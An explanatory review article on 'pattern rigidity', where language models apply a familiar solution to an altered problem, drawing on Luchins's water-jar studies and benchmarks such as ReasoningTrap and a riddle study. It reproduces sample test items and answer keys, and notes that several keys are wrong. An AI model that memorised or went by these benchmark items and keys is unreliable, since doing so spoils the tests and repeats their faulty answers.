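# Pattern rigidity in large language models: applying a familiar solution to a problem it does not fit

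## What pattern rigidity means

Pattern rigidity is an error in which a large language model solves a familiar problem instead of the one in the prompt, even though the prompt includes the detail that distinguishes them. Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle is one example. In the original, a pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, with each number the sum of the two before it. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave language models many altered puzzles, including a version of this one in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". Infertile rabbits have no young, so the number of pairs stays at one. An ordinary language model gave that answer, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning as trivial, took the rabbits to be only "temporarily infertile", and answered with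 Fibonacci growth.

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, computing at each step what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing. They train a reasoning model further to write out long working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted single steps from the working of one Claude Opus model on 486 medical questions, and the answer changed less than 2 per cent of the time. Redundancy may explain part of this result, since the remaining steps can contain the same information, but the result is still a reason not to take a trace at face value.

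The reasoning model applied a solution template to the rabbit puzzle. A solution template is a learned method that is right for a familiar class of problems. Here it is the rule of adding the last two totals, but a line of argument or a document form can be a template too. Fibonacci's own puzzle, for which the rule is correct, is the familiar original. The puzzle with the infertile pair is an altered version, and the infertility is the changed condition that makes the template wrong. Using templates is usually reasonable, because most puzzles that look like Fibonacci's are Fibonacci's, and a solver who worked each one out from scratch would be slow and probably wrong more often.

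### Luchins's water jars

Psychologists had described much the same mistake in people decades earlier. Shulman's *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1951) traces the work to unpublished experiments that Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. They had people solve several problems by one method, then gave them a problem with an obvious, simple solution, which people usually overlooked. Abraham Luchins developed the idea into a very large series of experiments, published in 1942, the best known of which uses water jars.

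The participant has three jars, A, B and C, and unlimited water, and must measure out a target amount. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the participant can fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. This formula, B − A − 2C, solves five practice problems in a row. It also solves the next two problems, called "critical" problems, but so does the simpler A − C. In one of these, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20, which is both 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 and 23 − 3. In the problem that follows, the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the target is 25. Here B − A − 2C gives 42, while A − C gives 25. The series ends with two more critical problems that both methods solve.

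*Einstellungs-Effekte* (Luchins and Luchins, 1996) gives results for 79 Brooklyn College students from the 1942 study. On the first two critical problems, 82 per cent of the answers used the long formula. On the problem with 28, 76 and 3, 56 per cent of the students failed to find the solution in the two and a half minutes allowed, although it takes only one subtraction of small numbers. On the last two problems, which came after that one, 64 per cent of the answers still used the formula. All 79 students had used the formula on the last two practice problems, which can be solved in other ways, so the sample leans towards people who already had the habit. But Shulman cites a similar figure, 77 per cent, for the first two critical problems in one of Luchins's studies of college freshmen.

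Such numbers mean little without a comparison group that had no practice, and the 1996 table doesn't include one. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), a popular summary of the monograph, reports that the control group found the short solution immediately, and that more than half of the practised subjects also found it after the warning "Don't be blind". This is a secondary account, but it agrees with what Shulman reports about the control groups in Berlin.

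The strength of the effect depends a good deal on who takes the test and how much they have practised. Luchins and Luchins repeated the task half a century later. Among 54 students who had likewise kept to the formula in the late practice problems, only 14 per cent failed the problem that the formula cannot solve, compared with 56 per cent in 1942. Luchins and Luchins suggest several reasons, including more participants with technical training, less drill in schools, and textbooks that had made the puzzle famous. The effects of these factors have been hard to separate. Crooks and McNeil varied the number of practice problems from none to 40 and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased, whereas Luchins had reported, anecdotally, that extra practice made no difference.

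Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked chess players' eyes while they looked at positions with a tempting familiar move. If the familiar move was good but not the best, some players chose it and kept looking at it throughout. If it was a blunder, every expert and most of the novices avoided it. So people can stick to a habit when it is only slightly worse than the best option and still drop it when it would lose them the game. The Brooklyn students who failed on 28, 76 and 3 are a closer parallel to the rabbit answer, because failing to solve a problem is worse than solving it by a longer method.

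### Four conditions

A working definition has to keep these cases apart. An output shows pattern rigidity if all of the following hold:

1. The output follows a solution template.
2. The template is wrong for this problem because of a changed condition.
3. The changed condition was available to the model.
4. The same model succeeds on a matched control, which is a problem with the same logic as the altered version but without the familiar wording.

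"Available" means that the condition appeared in text the model processed, whether in the prompt, an accompanying document, or an earlier part of the conversation. A matched control for the rabbit problem might ask how many pairs of gloves a drawer holds after a year if it starts with one pair and nobody adds or removes any. A model that fails this control has a problem other than misapplying the Fibonacci solution.

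A familiar method can give a correct answer even when a shorter one exists. A student who uses the long formula to measure 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3 does get 20 units. This habit is harmless and may even be sensible, since Shulman points out that a practised person applies the long method in seconds and would probably need longer to look for the short one. But whether it is an error depends on the task. In the water-jar experiments of *Mind the Trap*, participants were told to use the simplest and shortest solution, so the long formula is an error. Similarly, Jang and colleagues ask how to measure 3 gallons with jugs of 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons. Filling the 5-gallon jug and pouring off 2 gallons does leave 3. This is a silly answer when there is a 3-gallon jug, but it is wrong only if the prompt asks for the simplest method.

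A response also doesn't count as pattern rigidity if the prompt leaves out the condition that makes the familiar solution a poor fit. In a well-known puzzle, a hotel with infinitely many rooms, all of them full, can still take a new guest if everybody moves up one room. Jang and colleagues changed the hotel to a parking garage with infinitely many spaces that is only "partially full", so the attendant can simply direct the new car to an empty space. If a user has this garage in mind but forgets to mention that it is partially full, a model that moves every car along one space has solved the problem in the prompt as well as anyone could, even though the user may be annoyed.

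Then there is plain lack of skill. One of the altered mathematics problems in the same test set asks for the minimum of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴, where x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2, "given that x = 1". Without the last clause, a standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives 16. With it, x is no longer free to vary. Substituting y = 2/z leaves the expression 1 + 16/z² + 4z⁴, whose minimum is 1 + 12 · 2^(2/3), or about 20. A model that answers 16 looks rigid. But the altered version also needs a different calculation, and perhaps the model cannot do it. The matched control is to ask for the minimum of 1 + 16/z² + 4z⁴ directly, with no trace of the old problem. If the model fails there too, the answer of 16 is no evidence of pattern rigidity. (A model that does fix x at 1 and then slips in the calculus has also made an error, but it did not follow the template, so the definition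 does not cover it.)

The matched control is the hardest part of the definition to get right. Rewording a problem can make it simpler as well as less familiar, and success on a simpler control proves too little. One success is also not enough, because language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Jang and colleagues put each question to each model 16 times in their main experiments. "Succeeds" therefore has to refer to a success rate, and the case for pattern rigidity depends on that rate being clearly higher on the control than on the altered version.

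### Strict and broad readings

The definition requires the changed condition to have been available but doesn't address whether the model registered it, which leaves two defensible readings.

On the strict reading, pattern rigidity means that the model registered the condition and overrode it. Jang and colleagues define their term "reasoning rigidity" in this sense, as setting aside fully understood conditions in favor of a familiar solution. They therefore try to separate misunderstanding a problem from misapplying a method to a problem correctly understood, and they count only the second. The usual evidence is a trace that states the condition correctly and then departs from it. The rabbit answer qualifies, since the model could hardly have reinterpreted the infertility as temporary without having registered it in some form.

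Under the broad reading, the condition only has to appear in the text. A model that prints the Fibonacci numbers without any working meets the broad reading, but we can't tell from the output whether it meets the strict one.

The strict reading gives the more precise diagnosis. If a model never took up the words "permanently infertile", making them more prominent may be enough, but that would hardly help a model that has already restated them and explained them away. The strict reading is hard to apply, though, because some models write no trace, and where there is one, the experiments of Basu and Chakraborty give reason not to assume that the written steps produced the answer. The distinction is not sharp in people either. According to the review of water-jar research in *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who are deliberately searching for another solution while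 thinking aloud keep starting with the wrong element of the old one, so the old method still influences them after they have noticed that something must change.

For these reasons, the following sections use the broad reading and mark the cases that also meet the strict one. The drawback is that the broad reading covers two different failures, and a high error rate on altered problems is not enough to tell which one occurred.

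### An unsettled name

"Pattern rigidity" is not a settled technical term, and the four conditions are a working definition. Older terms each cover slightly different ground. Luchins used "mechanization" and *Einstellung*, a German word for attitude. *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving* lists related terms. A "mental set" is the harm done when earlier experience with similar problems brings to mind a familiar but inappropriate solution. "Functional fixedness" concerns objects, as when people fail to see that a box of candles could serve as a shelf. "Negative transfer" occurs when old associations interfere with new ones.

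The word "rigidity" was already ambiguous in 1950. Shulman quotes two doctoral theses from that year, both of which used water jar problems to study the effects of stress. Harris defined rigidity as the inability to change methods when the old one is "no longer appropriate", and Cowen as the tendency to keep a method that no longer offers the most direct and efficient solution. Someone who reaches the right answer by an unnecessarily long method is rigid by Cowen's definition but may not be by Harris's. The working definition follows Harris's. "Einstellung effect" would therefore be a poor substitute for the name "pattern rigidity", because much of the classic evidence for that effect concerns solutions that are correct but long.

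Researchers applied these ideas to language models in stages. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) started from the Einstellung effect and tested models on a British quiz-show puzzle in which the player sorts sixteen words into four groups despite deliberately misleading associations. GPT-4 did much worse than expert human players. But the puzzle is not a changed version of a familiar problem whose known solution a model could carry over, so it tests something looser than the four conditions describe.

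*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) came closer to Luchins's design. It gave models sums that need several steps and sums that allow a shortcut, in both orders. The paper is more useful for the term "mental set" than for its results. Each condition had six problems, so a single answer changes a score by about 17 percentage points. In one comparison, GPT-4o did better on the shortcut problems after the long ones (0.66 against 0.33), though one might expect a mental set to make it do worse.

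The closest named concept is Jang and colleagues' "reasoning rigidity", which they distinguish from hallucination, where a model makes things up. Reasoning rigidity is narrower than pattern rigidity because it requires the strict reading, and their tests cover only mathematics and puzzles. Basu and Chakraborty use the same term for a different problem, in which a model's answer stays the same whatever its written steps contain, so a model could score well on one kind of reasoning rigidity and badly on the other.

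## Overriding a condition the model has understood

A wrong answer alone can't show that a model understood a condition before overriding it. To test for reasoning rigidity, Jang and colleagues therefore developed a way to score understanding separately from the answer. Their test set, ReasoningTrap, released in May 2025, contains 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles.

### Making the altered problems

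Jang and colleagues adapted the mathematics problems from two collections that researchers often use to test language models. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students. MATH500 is a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, of which they used only the hardest grade. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each of 90 AIME problems and 130 MATH500 problems. o4-mini then checked that each variant was consistent and solvable and had a different solution from the original. A person with mathematical training reviewed the variants that passed. Of the 1,100 variants, 34 from AIME and 50 from MATH500 remained.

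Altering a problem can make it much simpler. In one original problem, Zou and Chou run six races, each result changes the odds of the next, and the solver must find the probability that Zou wins exactly five. In GPT-4o-mini's variant, there is a single race, which Zou wins, and the solver must find the probability that Zou wins exactly one race out of one.

The 80 puzzles are similar variations on ten well-known ideas. In one classic puzzle, the solver must work out how to find the one heavy coin among twelve with a balance scale. In the altered version, there is a rumour that one coin is heavier, but "all coins are actually identical", and the solver must say which coin is heavier. The correct answer is that none of them is. Where a change left several plausible answers, Jang and colleagues added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

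Jang and colleagues print six of the mathematics problems with their answers, and three of those answers are wrong. One problem is to find every real x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key includes x = −1, which makes the denominator zero. Another is to find the least value of a + b. The key gives one, but none exists because b can be any number above 1. In the third, the letters a to i stand for the numbers 1 to 9, a to f must be consecutive, and the task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The key gives 1/36, but (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.

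Six problems are a small sample, but other users of the set also discarded many of its problems. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) removed near-duplicates and problems with ambiguous or ill-defined answers, keeping 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles. Faulty answer keys may also distort the comparison between models with and without long reasoning, because a model that works for longer is probably more likely to notice that x = −1 is impossible and be marked wrong as a result.

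### Two measures

The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs in a reasoning trace that are closer in content to the solution of the familiar original problem than to the correct solution of the altered version. To measure closeness, a program turns each paragraph and each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content, then compares the lists.

In an invented example, a trace on the infertile rabbits problem has five paragraphs. Their similarities to the Fibonacci solution are 0.41, 0.55, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.70, and their similarities to the correct solution are 0.63, 0.58, 0.49, 0.44 and 0.42. The last three paragraphs are closer to the Fibonacci solution, so the ratio is 3/5, or 60 per cent. The size of the difference does not affect the ratio, so a paragraph that scores 0.56 for the Fibonacci solution and 0.55 for the correct one counts as much as a paragraph that scores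 0.9 and 0.2.

Jang and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed as the contamination ratio rose to about 40 per cent, then fell sharply. In reasoning models' wrong answers, contamination also grew through the trace. This is consistent with the model starting on the right problem and drifting to the familiar one, but the ratio may describe the error without explaining it, because a model that is solving the wrong problem will write paragraphs that resemble the wrong solution. A paragraph that mentions Fibonacci only to rule it out can also count as contaminated.

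The other measure, p-pass@1, is accuracy among only those answers whose trace shows that the model understood the conditions:

p-pass@1 = correct answers with understanding ÷ all answers with understanding

Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. A judge decides that 12 of the traces show understanding, and 6 of those 12 have correct answers. One of the other four is also correct. Ordinary accuracy is 7/16, or 44 per cent, while p-pass@1, which counts only the 12 traces that show understanding, is 6/12, or 50 per cent.

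The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the first 15 paragraphs of the trace alongside the question and the correct solution. It is instructed to check whether any part of the output resembles at least one step of the correct solution, rather than whether the model understood the changed condition. A trace could therefore pass because of a line of algebra that the familiar and correct solutions share. The judge also has little evidence to assess when a model writes almost nothing. Basu and Chakraborty found that one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 62 per cent of their medical questions with a single token (a word or part of one).

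Comparing p-pass@1 between models raises a subtler problem. Suppose the model in the example again gets 7 of 16 answers right with its thinking mode on, but the judge now finds understanding in all 16 traces. Its p-pass@1 falls from 50 to 44 per cent, although it solved the problem as often as before. A fall in p-pass@1 is therefore more convincing when ordinary accuracy also falls.

### Thinking on and off

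Jang and colleagues compared seven pairs of models, each consisting of an ordinary model and a reasoning counterpart. Some pairs are the same model with its thinking mode off and on. Every prompt asked the model to reason step by step, so the comparison is effectively between shorter and longer reasoning. The table gives p-pass@1 in per cent for six of the pairs, with the ordinary model's score before the arrow and the reasoning model's after it.

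| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, off → on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | 45.1 → 33.3 | 50.5 → 34.6 | 74.3 → 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off → on | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, off → on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
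| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 59.1 → 49.2 | 56.0 → 47.6 | 40.9 → 39.1 |

Thinking lowered scores in all 18 comparisons, but by very different amounts. It roughly halved Qwen3-235B's score on all three sets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost less than a point on the AIME problems, where a single question is worth about three points, and 14 points on the puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped somewhat on AIME and barely changed on the other two sets. These results are much stronger evidence about the Qwen3 models than about reasoning models in general.

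The best evidence of a model overriding something it understood comes from the puzzles. With thinking on, the judge found understanding in 97 per cent of Qwen3-235B's traces, yet only 38 per cent of its answers were correct. With thinking off, the figures were 86 and 65 per cent. The puzzles need very little skill, so it is hard to attribute the gap to a lack of ability. Some of it may come from the marking, though. The prompt for the 3-gallon jug puzzle doesn't specify the simplest method, but the key includes only that one, so a longer method that works doesn't match the key.

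Ordinary accuracy matters because extra reasoning training helped some models on balance even though their p-pass@1 fell. QwQ-32B answered the puzzles correctly 38.4 per cent of the time, against 30.2 for its ordinary counterpart, but its p-pass@1 was slightly lower because the judge found understanding in far more of its traces. The same happened on the AIME problems with DeepScaleR 1.5B, one of the smallest models that Jang and colleagues tested. Its ordinary accuracy was 33.8 per cent, against 24.6 for the model it came from, while its p-pass@1 was about two points lower.

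OpenAI's models are missing from the table because they don't form a clean pair. Jang and colleagues compare o3-mini and o4-mini with two versions of GPT-4o, which scored 46.3 and 42.9 per cent on the altered MATH500 problems. The reasoning model o3-mini did better than both, at 49.6. In the main comparison o4-mini scored 39.1, the same as its score at the lowest of three settings for reasoning effort. At the highest setting it scored 53.5, more than either version of GPT-4o. More reasoning effort mostly helped o4-mini, though on AIME its score rose from 31.3 at low effort to 42.0 at medium and then fell to 36.9 at high.

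ReasoningTrap pairs each altered problem with its original, but it has no matched controls in the sense of the four conditions. Qwen3-32B with thinking on scored 75.4 per cent on the original AIME problems and 33.3 per cent on the altered ones, but the two sets may not be equally hard. AIME answers are always whole numbers, whereas one altered problem, about two people swimming across a river, has the answer 264(√749 − 7)/√851. On the mathematics problems in particular, a low score on the altered version could result from a harder calculation as well as a misapplied template.

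### Three patterns in the traces

Jang and colleagues sorted the ways traces go wrong into three patterns. In the first, which they call "interpretation overload", the model considers several readings of the question instead of accepting the straightforward one, and may switch between them partway through. The "temporarily infertile" rabbits are an example.

"Input distrust" means that the model attributes an unusual condition to a typing error, a bad translation or another mistake in the prompt. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. One altered prompt includes the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", but some models treated the sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. Lee and colleagues quote part of a similar trace, in which a model supposes that the problem "has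 a typo and meant that B and D are distinct".

With "partial instruction attention", the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones. This seems to best describe why models given an AIME problem that specifies that z is a "positive real number" treated z as a complex number of modulus 4 (a number with a real and an imaginary part, at distance 4 from zero). The pattern also occurs outside altered problems. *When Thinking Fails* tested more than 20 models on two sets of instruction-following tasks and found that step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy, in some cases because the model neglected a simple constraint.

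Distrust is the clearest case of pattern rigidity on the strict reading, because a model can hardly call a condition a typo without having registered it. Partial attention fits the strict reading badly, because a model that missed the words "positive real number" did not override a condition it had fully understood. Jang and colleagues' definition would seem to exclude such cases. The broad reading includes all three patterns.

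### Attempts at a remedy

Because longer reasoning seemed to cause the errors, Jang and colleagues tried cutting it short. They let Qwen3-32B think for a fixed number of tokens, then inserted a sentence saying that the user's time was limited and the model had to answer now. With a 2,000-token limit, its p-pass@1 on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3 to 53.7 per cent. With 6,000 tokens it was 44.1 per cent, and with 10,000 it was 39.8. But the 2,000-token limit also cut the score on the original AIME problems from 75.4 to 31.1 per cent, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of problem the model will face.

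The experiment is more useful as evidence about the error. When the model had to stop early, its ordinary accuracy on the altered problems rose from 29.6 to 51.5 per cent. P-pass@1 rose with it, so the judge's opinion of the traces doesn't account for the gain. The model therefore had the skill to solve at least some of the problems that it got wrong with more time. Because the model and the problems were the same, the result partly serves as a matched control, although Jang and colleagues used only four answers per question, against 16 in the main comparison.

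They also tried telling the model that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions as written. The best of three such hints raised the altered AIME score to 45.3 per cent, almost exactly what Qwen3-32B scored with thinking off. The score on the original problems also rose, to 81.4 per cent. On MATH500, the same hint raised the altered score from 34.6 to 46.9 per cent and barely changed the original score. Picking the best of three hints after seeing the results slightly overstates the benefit, but hinting is clearly the more practical of the two remedies.

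Lee and colleagues intervene during the reasoning instead. Their method monitors the numbers a model computes internally at each token for abrupt changes that reverse direction. When it finds one, it inserts a sentence such as "Wait. I am shifting my reasoning", followed by a prompt to check the new direction against the text. On the 52 mathematics problems they had kept, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 48.1 to 54.6 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a newer and stronger model, gained only about two points, which is roughly how much results varied between runs.

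They also tried stopping the model at such a moment if it was already confident about its next token. This lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy to 33.1 per cent and left Qwen3-4B's unchanged. Shortening the reasoning is therefore not enough alone, and the success of Jang and colleagues' 2,000-token limit may depend on the model and on where the reasoning is cut off. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes cutting the reasoning just before it is likely to get stuck and restarting from there, which improved results on ordinary mathematics and science problems.

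### Is it reasonable to assume a typo?

People do make mistakes when they copy out a puzzle. If nearly everyone who writes about maturing rabbits wants the answer to Fibonacci's original puzzle, a model that gives that answer may be serving its users well. Jang and colleagues concede that suspecting an error is "not inherently incorrect".

Whether the suspicion is reasonable depends on how likely the strange wording is to arise by accident. Take some invented figures. Suppose 99 per cent of people who send a prompt of this general kind intend the original problem, and 1 per cent intend an altered one. Someone who intends the original produces this exact wording by mistake with probability 0.001. Someone who intends an alteration produces it with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user meant the original is

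(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

So the user probably meant what the prompt says, even though 99 in 100 such users want the original. If the typo probability were 0.01, the probability of a mistake would be about 0.66, and suspecting one would be justified. A mistake and an intentional change are equally likely when the typo probability is about 0.005.

The objection therefore works for only some altered problems. A typo might drop a digit or a "not", but it won't produce the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", and it is hard to see how anyone could type "permanently infertile" by accident. For conditions like these, the probability of a typo must be far below one in 200. But Jang and colleagues made some of their puzzles by leaving out a constraint, which a forgetful user might also do. AIME problems raise a similar doubt, because for a model familiar with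 the contest, an answer that isn't a whole number is some evidence of a mistake in the problem.

Even when a typo is the likelier explanation, silently solving the original problem is a poor response. If the chance of a typo is 66 per cent, about one user in three gets an answer to the wrong problem and may not notice. The model could instead solve the problem as written and mention that the standard version has a different answer, which would give the other users one extra sentence to read. The test gives no credit for mentioning the standard version, because each mathematics prompt asks for a single final answer and is scored by exact match.

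The hint experiment also partly tests the objection. If reasonable suspicion fully explained the errors, a model that had been told there were no typing errors should have solved most of the problems. Qwen3-32B still got more than half of the altered AIME problems wrong. But the hint raised its score to match its score with thinking off, so distrust of the prompt may well explain a good part of the accuracy this model lost on AIME with thinking on.

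### Newer reasoning models

The models in Jang and colleagues' comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated it on ReasoningTrap with the reasoning models of 2026. Lee and colleagues' study is recent, but it used three small models and always left thinking on. The problems in that study were still difficult after cleaning, since the three models solved between 47 and 57 per cent of the mathematics problems without the intervention. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) includes newer models but doesn't give separate scores for thinking on and off, so it can't show what thinking adds.

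Trick questions are the nearest substitute. Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues built *DNR Bench*, a set of prompts designed to trigger unnecessary reasoning, because they argue that stronger reasoning also brings unnecessary attempts at problem-solving. *BrainBench* (2026) sorts its trick questions into 20 categories. On questions that turn on a negation or an exception, GPT-5.4 with thinking had the lowest score of the models tested, 47 per cent, and the much older and smaller GPT-4o Mini had the highest, 73 per cent. On questions where a default assumption misleads, which are closer to pattern rigidity, Claude Opus with thinking had the highest score, 87 per cent, and GPT-4o Mini had the lowest, 7 per cent. Neither ranking deserves much weight, because all the listed scores are roughly multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each is based on few answers.

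Visual tasks provide evidence that newer models' long reasoning can entrench a mistake. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined 293 failed attempts by three open models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, to solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. The models typically formed a wrong belief in the first few steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. They often invented evidence for that belief, even after working out a correct alternative. Because the sample includes only failures, it can't show how often later reasoning corrects an early mistake, since those attempts would probably have succeeded. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang et al., 2026) also found that an early guess influences the reasoning that follows, and that this influence persisted under every remedy tested.

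More reasoning helped on one kind of altered problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave models counterfactual arithmetic, in which a familiar rule no longer holds. By default, the models mostly worked straight through from start to finish. Forcing them to go back over their steps, sometimes just by making the working begin with "Okay", improved performance by up to 60 per cent. The familiar method was the quick one in these problems, so the models needed more checking to avoid it. A model with less room to think has less chance to use the familiar method in the ReasoningTrap puzzles, where that method is the long one.

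## Choosing a method by how the problem looks

The infertile-rabbit puzzle shares its animals, its months and most of its wording with Fibonacci's original. One explanation of pattern rigidity is that the model chooses a method based on resemblances like these before analyzing what the problem requires.

This explanation covers several processes that can look alike in a wrong answer. Suppose the familiar rabbit puzzle asks for the number of pairs in the 12th month, and an altered version makes the original pair infertile and asks about the 15th month, so that the correct answer is one. A model that has memorised the original answer gives 144, the 12th Fibonacci number, while one that has memorised the method calculates the 15th and gives 610. A model might also respond to sentence structure itself, if a certain order of nouns and verbs usually precedes a certain kind of answer in the training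 text, even when the words mean something else.

The wrong answer 610 is a clearer sign of pattern rigidity than the other wrong answer, 144, because a model could give 144 without applying any method.

### Riddles without a trick

Riddles are a convenient test because a question that sounds like a riddle nearly always has a trick. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal reading gives the answer.

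In one of the riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solver has to explain how this is possible, and the usual answer is that his horse's name is Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday. There is nothing left to explain, since Monday is the day after Sunday, and a solver who still brings up the horse has found a trick in a question that has none. (The main results do accept a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday, because the story would be logically possible. A stricter scoring led to the same conclusions.)

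Fascendini and colleagues put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, for 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether each answer was correct and whether it relied on a trick or on a literal reading, and its judgements closely matched a person's on a sample. One hundred adults from Princeton's pool of research participants each answered three real riddles and three altered versions from the same set, with no time limit.

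The models answered 84.9 per cent of the real riddles correctly, but only 50.7 per cent of the altered versions. People did better on the altered versions, with 80.5 per cent correct, than on the real riddles, with 50.5 per cent. Of the models' errors on the altered versions, 90.8 per cent came from looking for a trick. The models gave a trick answer to 49.7 per cent of the altered versions, compared with 11.6 per cent for people. People's typical mistake was to take a real riddle literally, which accounted for 57.6 per cent of their errors on the real riddles.

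The results behind these averages differ widely between models. The last column of the table shows the share of the 30 real riddles that each model could complete almost word for word from the opening words. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Real riddles correct | Altered versions correct | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
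| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the real riddles and worst on the altered ones. Unlike the other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only about 3 per cent of the altered versions. Without Gemini, the average score on those versions falls to 46 per cent.

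The models answered without thinking mode, so the study does not test extended reasoning. The prompt also asked for the answer before the explanation, so the sentence the judge used to identify the strategy may not describe how the model reached its answer.

The comparison with people has a weakness too. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human responses because the participant already knew the riddle, but they could not do the same for the models, whose training data probably included many of the riddles. Somebody who has never heard the cowboy riddle cannot misapply its answer. A closer comparison would use people who know the originals by heart, as Luchins's students knew their formula by the time they reached the critical problems. The human scores do show that the altered questions are easy to understand, so the wording is unlikely to explain the models' errors.

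### Remembering the original

Fascendini and colleagues tested how well each model knew the real riddles by giving it the first 40 per cent of each riddle's words and asking it to continue exactly as in the original. A program scored how closely the continuation matched the rest of the riddle, from 0 to 1, and a riddle counts as recalled in the table if the score was at least 0.8. All nine models could complete a famous riddle about an echo, but there were some riddles that no model could complete.

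The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high on the real riddle and 0.76 times as high on the altered one. For a model that starts with a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, this corresponds to a chance of about 59 per cent on the real riddle and 43 per cent on the altered one.

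This is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways. But the analysis controls for differences in riddle difficulty and model ability, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. If the models were working out both answers from the content, it would be hard to explain why the same memory goes with success on one version and failure on the other.

Memory alone doesn't determine how well a model does on altered riddles, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recalled 43 per cent of the riddles, but Claude scored 35 per cent on the altered versions and Gemini scored 86 per cent. Gemini had apparently memorised about as much, but still answered the altered questions as written.

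### Is looking for a trick sound statistics?

If nearly every question that sounds like a riddle has a trick, it is reasonable for a model to look for one. Fascendini and colleagues reply to this objection that calling the behaviour rational inference from surface features, instead of pattern matching, only renames it, because the models still do not check whether the content calls for a trick.

The reply is fair, but it leaves out how good the bet is. Suppose that one riddle-like question in a hundred has no trick. At the rates in the table, Claude Opus 4.6 would answer 97.1 per cent of all of them correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 95.9 per cent, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is far better on the ones without a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score higher overall only if more than about 3 per cent of the questions had no trick. Someone who cares only about the total number of correct answers could therefore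 prefer Claude Opus 4.6.

That preference would have little support. Claude Opus 4.6's lead on the real riddles is 1.7 percentage points, which is about half a riddle out of 30 and could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores suggest that a model can handle the altered versions with almost no loss of accuracy on the real ones, so a model may not have to favor one over the other. The usual frequency of tricks is useful when a question is ambiguous, but there is hardly any doubt about how to read a question in which a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday.

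### Memorised answers and memorised methods

The riddle study codes memorised answers and memorised methods under the same heading. The echo riddle describes something that speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. In the altered version, it speaks with a mouth, hears with ears and has a body, and the answer is a person. A model that still answers "an echo" has probably recalled the old answer, whereas one that invents a new trick has applied a general habit.

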